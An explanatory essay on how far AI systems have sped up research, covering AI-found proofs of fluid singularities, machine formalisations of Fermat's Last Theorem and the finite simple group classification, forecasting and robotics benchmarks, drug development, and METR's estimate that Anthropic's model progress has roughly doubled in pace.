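In 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. It had learned partly from records of human games. A year later, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing itself. David Silver and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that after 36 hours of training it played better than the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days it beat that version by 100 games to none.

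AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in those three days, spending about 0.4 seconds on each move. At that rate a game of 200 moves takes 80 seconds, so a single copy playing without a break would have finished about 3,200 games. DeepMind reached the total by running roughly 1,500 games at once. A person who played five games a day would need about 2,700 years to play that many.

All this practice was useful only because AlphaGo Zero could learn from it. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations and found better moves than its neural network would have chosen alone. Training then made the network's own choices more like the results of the search. DeepMind's researchers invented this method, but the program learned how to play by itself. It rediscovered many standard opening sequences and later preferred some new ones.

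### A singularity in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. In 1934, the mathematician Jean Leray proved that they have solutions in a generalised sense. Nobody knew whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

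OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that a singularity can develop in a fluid. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and becomes longer, thinner and faster, while its total energy stays finite. The Clay Institute had offered the prize for a proof of any one of four statements, and OpenAI proved the two that allow an outside force. Terence Tao reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) that two other mathematicians released a heavily AI-assisted proof in November that a singularity can also develop without an outside force.

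On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on every open prize problem and some easier ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 of them solved one of the easier problems by showing that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can produce a singularity without an outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. During the project, the staff also switched to a further-trained version of the model and passed the most useful ideas between groups.

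The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, who mainly chose problems, moved agents and spread ideas.

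### A hundred years of work

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do 880,000 agent-hours of work. A year has about 8,766 hours, so this is about 100 years of continuous work, or 440 years for a person who works 2,000 hours a year. The true total is probably lower, because some agents joined partway through.

OpenAI says that the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. Over 880,000 agent-hours, that is 41 tokens a second for each agent. If we again assume that a person thinks at the equivalent of one token a second for eight hours a day, each agent wrote 41 times faster than the person thinks and worked three times as many hours. The 10,000 agents together therefore produced about 1.2 million times as much as one person would have, mostly because there were so many of them.

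The calculation also puts a limit on how much serial speed could have contributed. At 41 tokens a second, one agent writes 13 million tokens in 88 hours, which would take the person about 450 working days. Agents could pass a line of reasoning to one another, but that could not make it longer than what one agent could write in the same 88 hours. Even at 100 tokens a second, the longest possible chain of thought would have matched about four and a half years of one person's work. Some mathematicians have studied these equations for their whole careers, so the machines did not succeed simply by following one line of thought for longer than people had.

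The number of agents is a less convincing explanation for the Euler result. A hundred agents working for 50 hours do 5,000 agent-hours of work, or two and a half working years. Even if those agents also wrote 41 tokens a second, their output would equal only about a hundred years of one person's thinking, and mathematicians have probably spent more than that on the question. The agents must have had some other advantage, perhaps better ideas than the specialists or more skill at combining what the specialists had already published.

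OpenAI's decision to start the project also suggests that the model's ability mattered, because the company was encouraged by how much better its new model was than earlier ones. OpenAI could have run thousands of copies of an older model months before, but nobody has published a test of whether those copies could have found the proof.

### The dispute over the method

OpenAI also started work because of rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It later learned that the rumours were about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force, but had not yet published their work. In Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about this work.

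Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI has denied all the allegations. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication, and that the proofs are very different. It accepts that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force. It also admits that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products may have helped to improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

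If Buckmaster is right, the 88 hours don't include work that two people had already done. Even if OpenAI is right on every point, the rumours gave its staff some help. A rumour that someone has solved a famous problem is evidence that current methods are good enough, which makes it more worthwhile to spend millions of dollars trying. Mathematicians usually have to choose a problem without that evidence.

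### Fermat's Last Theorem, again

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, more than 350 years after Pierre de Fermat wrote it down. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude formalised the proof, which means rewriting it in a form a computer can check. Formalising is hard because mathematicians skip steps that seem obvious and rely on centuries of earlier work, while a formal proof must include every step.

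Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean. The final proof contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems, or one for every 32 seconds of the project. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and sometimes told the agents what to do next, but contributed no mathematics. Anthropic says the agents followed a published simplification of Wiles's proof and adapted 106 files from two earlier human projects.

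Language models are well suited to formalising proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker gives the model immediate feedback, as the result of a game does in Go.

The first attempts with Claude failed because the agents lost track of each other's work. The agents succeeded after switching to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes the platform as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent working on one statement can assume the statements below it before anyone has proved them, so the agents could work on many levels of the argument at once.

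A known proof makes this way of working much easier, because it shows in advance which statements are likely to be true and useful. Someone looking for a new proof has to discover that along the way. The agents still made mistakes translating the statements, so other agents usually checked each one before any agent tried to prove it. On the ninth day, they found a false statement, corrected it and finished that branch of the proof in under three hours.

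The obvious human comparison is a project led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London, which has funding from October 2024 to September 2029. Comparing its five years with Claude's 11 days is misleading in two ways. Buzzard's team is for now assuming deep results that mathematicians already had by the late 1980s, so it does not aim to finish the whole proof in that time. It is also writing general theorems that other people can read and reuse. Claude proved several famous theorems only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs, and about two in five of the theorem statements in its files repeat another one word for word.

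The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. Wiles had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude showed that machines can carry out a very long technical task when people have worked out how to do it.

The project also shows how unreliable estimates of working time can be. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening. An agent expected another step to take weeks, but it took two hours and sixteen minutes. Most speed-up figures rely on guesses about how long people would take, and those guesses could be just as wrong.

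A computer check is only as reliable as the checking program. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that allowed a very short, false proof of the theorem to pass. Anthropic's team recompiled all the theorems from scratch, and a separately written version of Lean's core also accepted every part of the proof. Another tool confirmed that the agents had proved the right statement.

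### Fifteen thousand pages in 24 days

In mathematics, a group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into finite simple groups, much as molecules break down into atoms. About 100 mathematicians proved in more than 500 articles that a certain list of finite simple groups is complete. Most people put the total length at about 15,000 pages, though Scientific American notes that some say closer to 10,000. The mathematicians announced in 1983 that they had finished, but filling one large gap took until 2004 and another 1,221 pages.

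A contributor to a Lean community discussion (2024) thought it would be hopeless to ask people to formalise the long proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but that AI might soon do it. Axiom announced in October, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), that its staff and dozens of AI agents had formalised the proof in 24 days, with 43.1 million lines of Lean. People had a larger part in this project than in Anthropic's. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, who gave the agents an initial plan drawn from 139 papers and books.

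Axiom's agents spent the 24 days mostly translating a proof that mathematicians had needed decades to find, so their speed should be compared with how fast people formalise proofs. Formalising the Feit–Thompson theorem, one important part of the classification, took 15 people six years, according to 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. The original paper is 255 pages long. At that rate, the same team would need about 350 years for 15,000 pages, so Axiom was more than 5,000 times faster.

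That figure is probably too high, because tools for formalising proofs have improved since then and later parts of the classification can reuse earlier ones. If it is ten times too high, the speed-up is still about 500. Scientific American reports a smaller case, in which an AI system from the company Math, Inc. formalised a proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions that a human team had been working on for two years.

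Han's article is mainly about FormaTheoria, a rival system developed by a team led from Tsinghua University. FormaTheoria took seven months to formalise four theorems from the classification of finite simple groups, including Feit–Thompson. The formalisation contains 30,298 statements, and its longest chain of dependent statements has 458 levels. If every statement took equally long, and agents could not start one until they had finished those it depended on, working in parallel could make the project at most about 66 times faster (30,298/458). FormaTheoria ran independent tasks side by side, which made the project 4.2 times faster.

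In early September, a member of the Tsinghua team said that formalising the whole classification was still a very long way off. Less than eight weeks later, Axiom announced that it had finished.

Axiom's project also produced some new mathematics. The agents and staff found 34 places where they had to depart significantly from the published proof. The most serious was in a 1986 argument that depended on a false claim, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). To repair the argument, Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the mathematicians behind the classification, to prove a new theorem based on ideas Solomon published in 1976. Formalising a proof can therefore lead to new discoveries, although this one relied on experts and a fifty-year-old theory.

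### Proofs about software

Computers can also check proofs about programs. The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel (the central part of an operating system). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 software libraries. The proofs contain about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

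Claude therefore wrote 900 times as many lines of proof as the seL4 team. At the team's rate, people would have needed 18,000 years to write them. But the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification says, while most of Claude's proofs show only that certain test programs will not crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that Claude's proofs apply to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of the chip and operating system.

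These guarantees are still useful because they cover every possible input up to the size limit. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many random inputs to see whether any makes it crash, but such tests can't try every possible input. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the work found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. Claude also showed that the data-compression code in the Linux kernel follows its published standard, a result closer to the seL4 proof.

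In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes deciding exactly what to prove. Anthropic largely avoided this problem by converting existing fuzz tests into statements to prove. As with Fermat's Last Theorem, people had already done a slow part of the work before the machines started.

### How long would one agent have taken?

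The number of agents and the hours they worked roughly indicate how much each mathematical project depended on having many agents. The table assumes that "dozens" means 50. If the work divides perfectly (λ = 1), one agent would need as many hours as all the agents together. If it divides as badly as in the experiment on rebuilding the program pandoc, where λ was about 0.4, many of those hours added little, and one agent would finish in far fewer.

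| Result | Type of work | Agents | Time taken | One agent, λ = 1 | One agent, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler singularity | New proof | 100 | 50 hours | 7 months | 13 days |
| Navier–Stokes singularity | New proof | 10,000 | 88 hours | 100 years | 5 months |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Known proof | 50 | 11 days | 1.5 years | 2 months |
| Finite simple groups | Known proof | 50 | 24 days | 3.3 years | 4 months |

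By these estimates, a single agent could have formalised either of the known proofs faster than people were likely to, so the advantage over people did not depend on using many agents. For Navier–Stokes, the range from five months to a century is too wide to show whether a single agent would be faster. The estimates assume that one agent could keep making progress for months without getting stuck, which current agents often fail to do.

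Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem took around 6 billion tokens, and finding the new proof of the Navier–Stokes singularity took about 22 times as many. The two projects used different models on problems of different difficulty, so the ratio does not measure how much harder discovery is than formalisation in general. But in OpenAI's own project, finding the proof also took longer than formalising it, at 88 hours compared with 17.

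### Attempts that fail

Companies have more reason to announce their successes than their failures. Suppose a company's agents attempt fifty problems and solve two within days, and the company publishes only those two. Readers see the two quick solutions but not the 4% success rate. Selection also exaggerates speed, because a problem the agents still haven't solved after a year never appears on a list of results that took days.

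OpenAI reported that its agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, more than half of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes. Willison calculates that, at GPT-6 Astra's public price, all the tokens would have cost $15 million, and those used on Navier–Stokes $6.5 million. The project was not a fair test of the agents on the other prize problems, because OpenAI moved agents away from them once Navier–Stokes looked more promising.

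Records of what machines have failed to do can also go out of date within weeks. The Riemann hypothesis was one of the prize problems still open when OpenAI's project began in September, and a proof made with AI settled it in November.

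## Does a speed-up in one field predict a speed-up in others?

The spread version of premise 4 is that other fields respond to faster thinking in the same way as the field where the speed-up happened. The claim that quick progress in mathematics "indicates" quick progress in medicine could mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

Suppose a farmer tries a new fertiliser on wheat and the harvest doubles. This proves that a crop's yield can be doubled. If barley, oats and rye respond just as well, the farmer can expect the same of other cereals. If the farmer also learns that the fertiliser works by supplying nitrogen, he or she can predict its effect on untested plants. Beans, for example, will gain little because bacteria in their roots already take nitrogen from the air.

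The easiest argument to make is that a speed-up is possible. It needs one real case and a fair estimate of how long people would have taken, and the formalisation of long mathematical proofs already provides both. But it doesn't show which field will be next. Induction, the step from observed cases to new ones, needs a varied sample, because ten successes in mathematics are a poor guide to medicine. An argument from a common cause needs an explanation of the speed-up and a reason to think that the same cause operates elsewhere. With a good enough explanation, one field can support a prediction about a very different one.

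### What made games and mathematics quick

Wrong answers waste very little time in games and mathematics. Suppose one in ten of a researcher's ideas is right, and each takes ten days to work out. If a computer can check an idea in an hour, the researcher will need about 100 days, on average, to find a right one. A machine that thinks a hundred times faster, but whose ideas are no better, will need about a day and a half. Now suppose each check takes a year and only one can run at a time. The researcher will need an average of 10.3 years, and the machine will need ten. Thinking a hundred times faster makes the work 71 times faster in the first case and 3% faster in the second.

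A model can also generate its own practice data when its answers are easy to check. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models that learn from whether their own attempts succeed, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself. They write that advances in biology may have to rely more on real-world feedback, which can be slower, noisier or more expensive.

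Games and mathematics also never have to wait for anything physical to happen. The table shows how far six fields share these three features.

| Field | Are answers cheap to check? | Can machines generate practice data? | Is the work free of physical waiting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes, with a proof checker | Yes | Yes |
| Software | Mostly, by running tests | Yes | Mostly |
| AI research | Partly: small tests are quick, large ones expensive | Yes, from small experiments | Partly: a training run can take three months or more |
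| Protein structure | No: a laboratory has to measure the shape | Hardly, but biologists had a large archive | Yes for predictions, no for measurements |
| Drug development | No: trials take years | Very little | No |
| Robotics | Yes: a camera can usually show whether the robot succeeded | Partly, in simulations | No: real robots take time to move |

Research on protein structure sped up enormously even though the field lacks most of these features. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which could take months or years to find in a laboratory. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shape from the amino acid sequence alone, and two of the company's researchers shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026). AlphaFold 2 learned mainly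 from more than 100,000 structures that biologists had measured over about fifty years and placed in a public archive. A field can therefore speed up without quick checks if slow past work has left enough data, but few fields have such an archive.

### A specialised program and a general model

AlphaGo Zero could play only Go. DeepMind later used a more general version of the method for chess and the Japanese game shogi, but it trained a separate network for each game, and people still had to set up the training each time. The success in Go was good evidence that the method would work in other games with exact rules, but poor evidence about fields without such rules.

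A general language model can write a proof, repair a program and control a robot with the same weights. This makes it a better basis for induction, because its successes in different fields are all evidence about one system. When a model improves at mathematics, researchers can test the same model on chemistry to see whether it has improved there too.

AI projects already cover a wide range of work. *From AGI to ASI* mentions projects that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, and compared hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. However, all of this work was done mainly on computers, and the drug hypotheses still need testing in laboratories and patients.

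More successes of this kind would not settle how general the models' ability is. One hypothesis is that the ability extends to most fields, and a rival is that it extends only to fields where answers are quick to check. Both predict success in mathematics and programming, so another theorem would not help us choose between them. A success or failure in a field where checks are slow would be much more informative. If the models have a 60% chance of matching experts there under the general hypothesis and a 10% chance under the rival, a success multiplies the odds of the general hypothesis against its rival by six, and a failure cuts those odds to a bit less than half of what they were.

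### Predicting the news

Forecasting world events is one such field, because nobody can check a prediction about next month until next month. The platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won in summer 2026 by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 93% of the time, so this was effectively a tie. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points.

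Four of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question, so the near tie depended on choosing the best bots.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion from a different set of questions. (Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.)

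The forecaster Robert de Neufville has used AI's progress in mathematics as evidence about its forecasting ability. In 2025, de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, partly because the models did not seem good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) drops this objection because models have since solved important open problems in mathematics. The inference is reasonable, and the tournament results support its conclusion. But de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and already knew how well bots were doing, so this was not a prediction that later came true.

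Forecasting is also more like mathematics than it seems. Developers can test a model on thousands of old questions whose outcomes are known, provided the model did not learn the outcomes in training. These questions play a similar role to the archive of protein structures. The near tie is therefore only moderate evidence against the easy-checks hypothesis.

The result also concerns accuracy rather than speed. A bot as accurate as a professional could answer far more questions in a day. But it could not get next month's evidence any sooner, and once it had considered everything known today, thinking faster would hardly improve its forecasts.

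### Where extra thinking hardly helps

Models do worse at some things that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a stricter score requires a model to answer all four variants correctly four times each. By that score, the five best models averaged 85.8%. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of all the models' wrong answers.

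Kelly and colleagues also measured how much models benefit from thinking for longer. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon met the stricter standard on 55.1% of the groups of mathematical and symbolic questions with its reasoning set to low, and on 97.5% with it set to high. On questions about pictures, the same change raised its score only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

This bears on premise 3 because a faster model could do more thinking before the same deadline. Extra speed would help this model a great deal on symbolic questions but very little on visual ones, where more reasoning seldom corrects a misread picture. The benefit of speed can therefore vary greatly between tasks, even for the same model.

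The test also casts doubt on using how hard people find a task to guess whether machines will master it next. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but hard for models. Across 19 types of question, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. So we can't assume that a machine able to prove a deep theorem can also count mugs, as we normally would with a person.

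Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that most people could answer and that at least one model had got wrong, so the test exaggerates how weak the models are overall. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions chosen because people find them easy. But the gap between models and people is closing quickly. On the visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, scored 73.9% by the stricter standard. Less than three months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%.

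### Language models that control robots

Robotics tests whether a model trained mainly on text and code can act in the physical world. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

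GPT-6.2 Astra always managed to play a melody on a toy piano, do a sum on an abacus and fit a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But no model could reliably load a dishwasher. In 90 attempts, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and none put a piece of laundry in the washing machine and left it there.

AI models have improved rapidly at controlling real robots. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 量子位, describes tests by the robotics company XDOF in which a two-armed robot tried 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

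These results could have two causes, which lead to different predictions about other fields. Perhaps robot skill comes from general ability. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that after GPT-6 Astra proved good at building 3D models on a computer, an OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm and some brushes. By the fifth attempt, it had produced a surprisingly good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge.

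Playground, a company that evaluates robot systems, gives broader evidence for this explanation in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). It found that language models better at coding are usually better at controlling robots too, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across 21 models. General language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots.

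The other possibility is special training, which fits the newest models better. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose only from 79 to 86, but the odds of outscoring a rival robot system rose about sixfold. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, the coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, while the odds rose only about 1.5 times. Playground believes that AI companies have started to train their models specifically for robots, though its data can't confirm this. If Playground is right, a field without such training may not see a similar jump.

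In either case, models could do the tasks well before they could do them quickly. In one test with real robots, the best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks, according to Playground. Counting failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. If the recent pace of improvement continued for another year, the best model would complete nine in ten, at about three minutes each. The whole tenfold speed-up would come from failing less often, with no increase in how fast the robot moves or the model thinks.

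### From protein structures to medicines

In drug development, a speed-up in one step has not yet sped up the steps that follow. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, so knowing the protein's shape helps chemists design them. Demis Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, which predicts these shapes. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding in November, its first drugs had not yet reached clinical trials. Its software has improved much faster. In February, the company reported that its latest system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how small molecules attach to proteins.

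Clinical trials have been getting slower. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) gives figures from IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers. Getting a drug through all its clinical trials took 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025, and the time to enrol patients rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) adds that the gaps between trials grew by three months.

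*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites an estimate that developing a drug can take up to 15 years. If trials took ten of those years and AI eliminated all the time spent before them, development would be only 1.5 times as fast.

These figures show how slow the process is, but not how much today's AI could shorten it. Much of the time they measure passed before current models existed. AI might also help shorten enrolment and the gaps between trials.

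AI may also already be helping more drugs pass Phase I, the first stage of human trials. Roland (2026), in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, reports that 75% of AI-assisted drugs from small companies passed this stage, a substantially higher rate than similar companies achieved without AI. In Phase II, which gives the first real indication of whether a drug works, AI-assisted drugs did about as well as others. The sample was small, and Roland sees an effect on success rates but not on overall speed.

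Higher success rates could still make medicine progress faster. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the US regulator's rough figures for the share of drugs that pass each phase: 70% in Phase I, 33% in Phase II and 25–30% in Phase III. Together, these rates mean that about 6% of drugs entering trials pass all three phases. If AI helped researchers choose drugs that passed Phase II twice as often, and the later rates stayed the same, twice as many of the drugs entering trials would become medicines, though each would still take ten years.

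So far there is little sign of this in Phase II, and by October 2026 the regulator had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed. It is due to decide on the closest candidate, zasocitinib, in early 2027, although people disagree about how much AI contributed to that drug's discovery.

### How long might other fields take to follow?

AI can improve at similar rates in different fields while remaining years behind in some of them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) builds on the finding that the length of software and research tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months, and perhaps every four months in 2024. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the task lengths differed, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

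Suppose that AI can do eight-hour tasks in software but only five-minute tasks in some other field. The gap is a factor of about a hundred, or between six and seven doublings. AI would reach eight-hour tasks in the other field in almost four years if task length doubled every seven months, or in a little over two years if it doubled every four.

Similar trends in different fields suggest a common cause, such as more computing power or better training methods, that improves models in all of them. These trends support the spread version more strongly than any single result in mathematics does. But METR can measure a trend only where somebody has made a test that is reasonably quick to score, so the fields in its sample resemble mathematics more than a typical field does.

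Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in narrow domains such as mathematics and computer security long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond. They add that experiments, supplies of specialised materials and regulations could hold technology back even after AI became generally superhuman. If so, medicine would speed up later than mathematics, first because machines would take longer to match medical researchers, and then because these other constraints would still slow progress.

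## How much has AI already sped up AI research?

The feedback version of premise 4 depends on AI research, because that research produces better AI. A modest speed-up in AI research could therefore matter more than an enormous one in formalising proofs.

*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes two opposed views of AI's role in research at the leading companies. Some observers think its growing role shows that full automation is coming, perhaps with a rapid acceleration in what AI can do. Others see AI as one more software tool and its use in research as unremarkable. Measurements could help settle the disagreement, but companies find it much easier to count what their agents do than to find out whether their models are improving faster as a result.

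### Twice the old pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure the pace itself. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or to 3.

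The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The answer also depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. If Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, 1.9 is an overestimate. But Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case including the rivals' models would be misleading.

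Anthropic's released models show less of the change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace. Including recent internal models makes that explanation much less plausible and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Factors other than AI can also speed up progress. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. These could include new ideas from human researchers. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, and linked this to reasoning models, which work through problems in many written steps. Those models first came out in 2024, during METR's comparison period, so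 they can't easily explain a further acceleration after October 2025, but another equally important invention could.

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old pace.

Outsiders can't check the 80% guess, so it is closer to expert testimony than to a published result. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers speed up.

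METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities work.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor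 of 1.97. Anthropic also wrote in the private version that it seemed plausible the company had passed two overall, though it thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

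### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, its researchers are getting about ten times as much work done. The argument has three steps.

Cotra starts by separating software from hardware. A model's capabilities depend on its "effective compute", which is the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods:

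effective compute = compute multipliers × training compute

A compute multiplier is an improvement in methods that has the same effect as more chips. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, the multiplier is two. Total effective compute is training compute times the multiplier from better software, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If total growth doubles while training compute grows at its old rate, software has to supply three times as much growth as before, since ½ + 3 × ½ = 2. If software used to supply two-thirds, it has to supply 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

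The next step goes from software progress to labour. Researchers need experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas, as well as time to think and write code. Cotra combines labour L and experiment compute K with a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

rate of software progress = A × L^½ × K^½

Here A is a constant, and the equal exponents mean that labour and compute matter equally. Doubling both doubles the rate of progress. Doubling labour alone multiplies it by only √2, a 41% increase, because researchers have half as much compute for each hour of work. With the same compute, making software progress twice as fast takes four times the labour, and making it three times as fast takes nine times the labour, so Cotra's range of two to three becomes four to nine.

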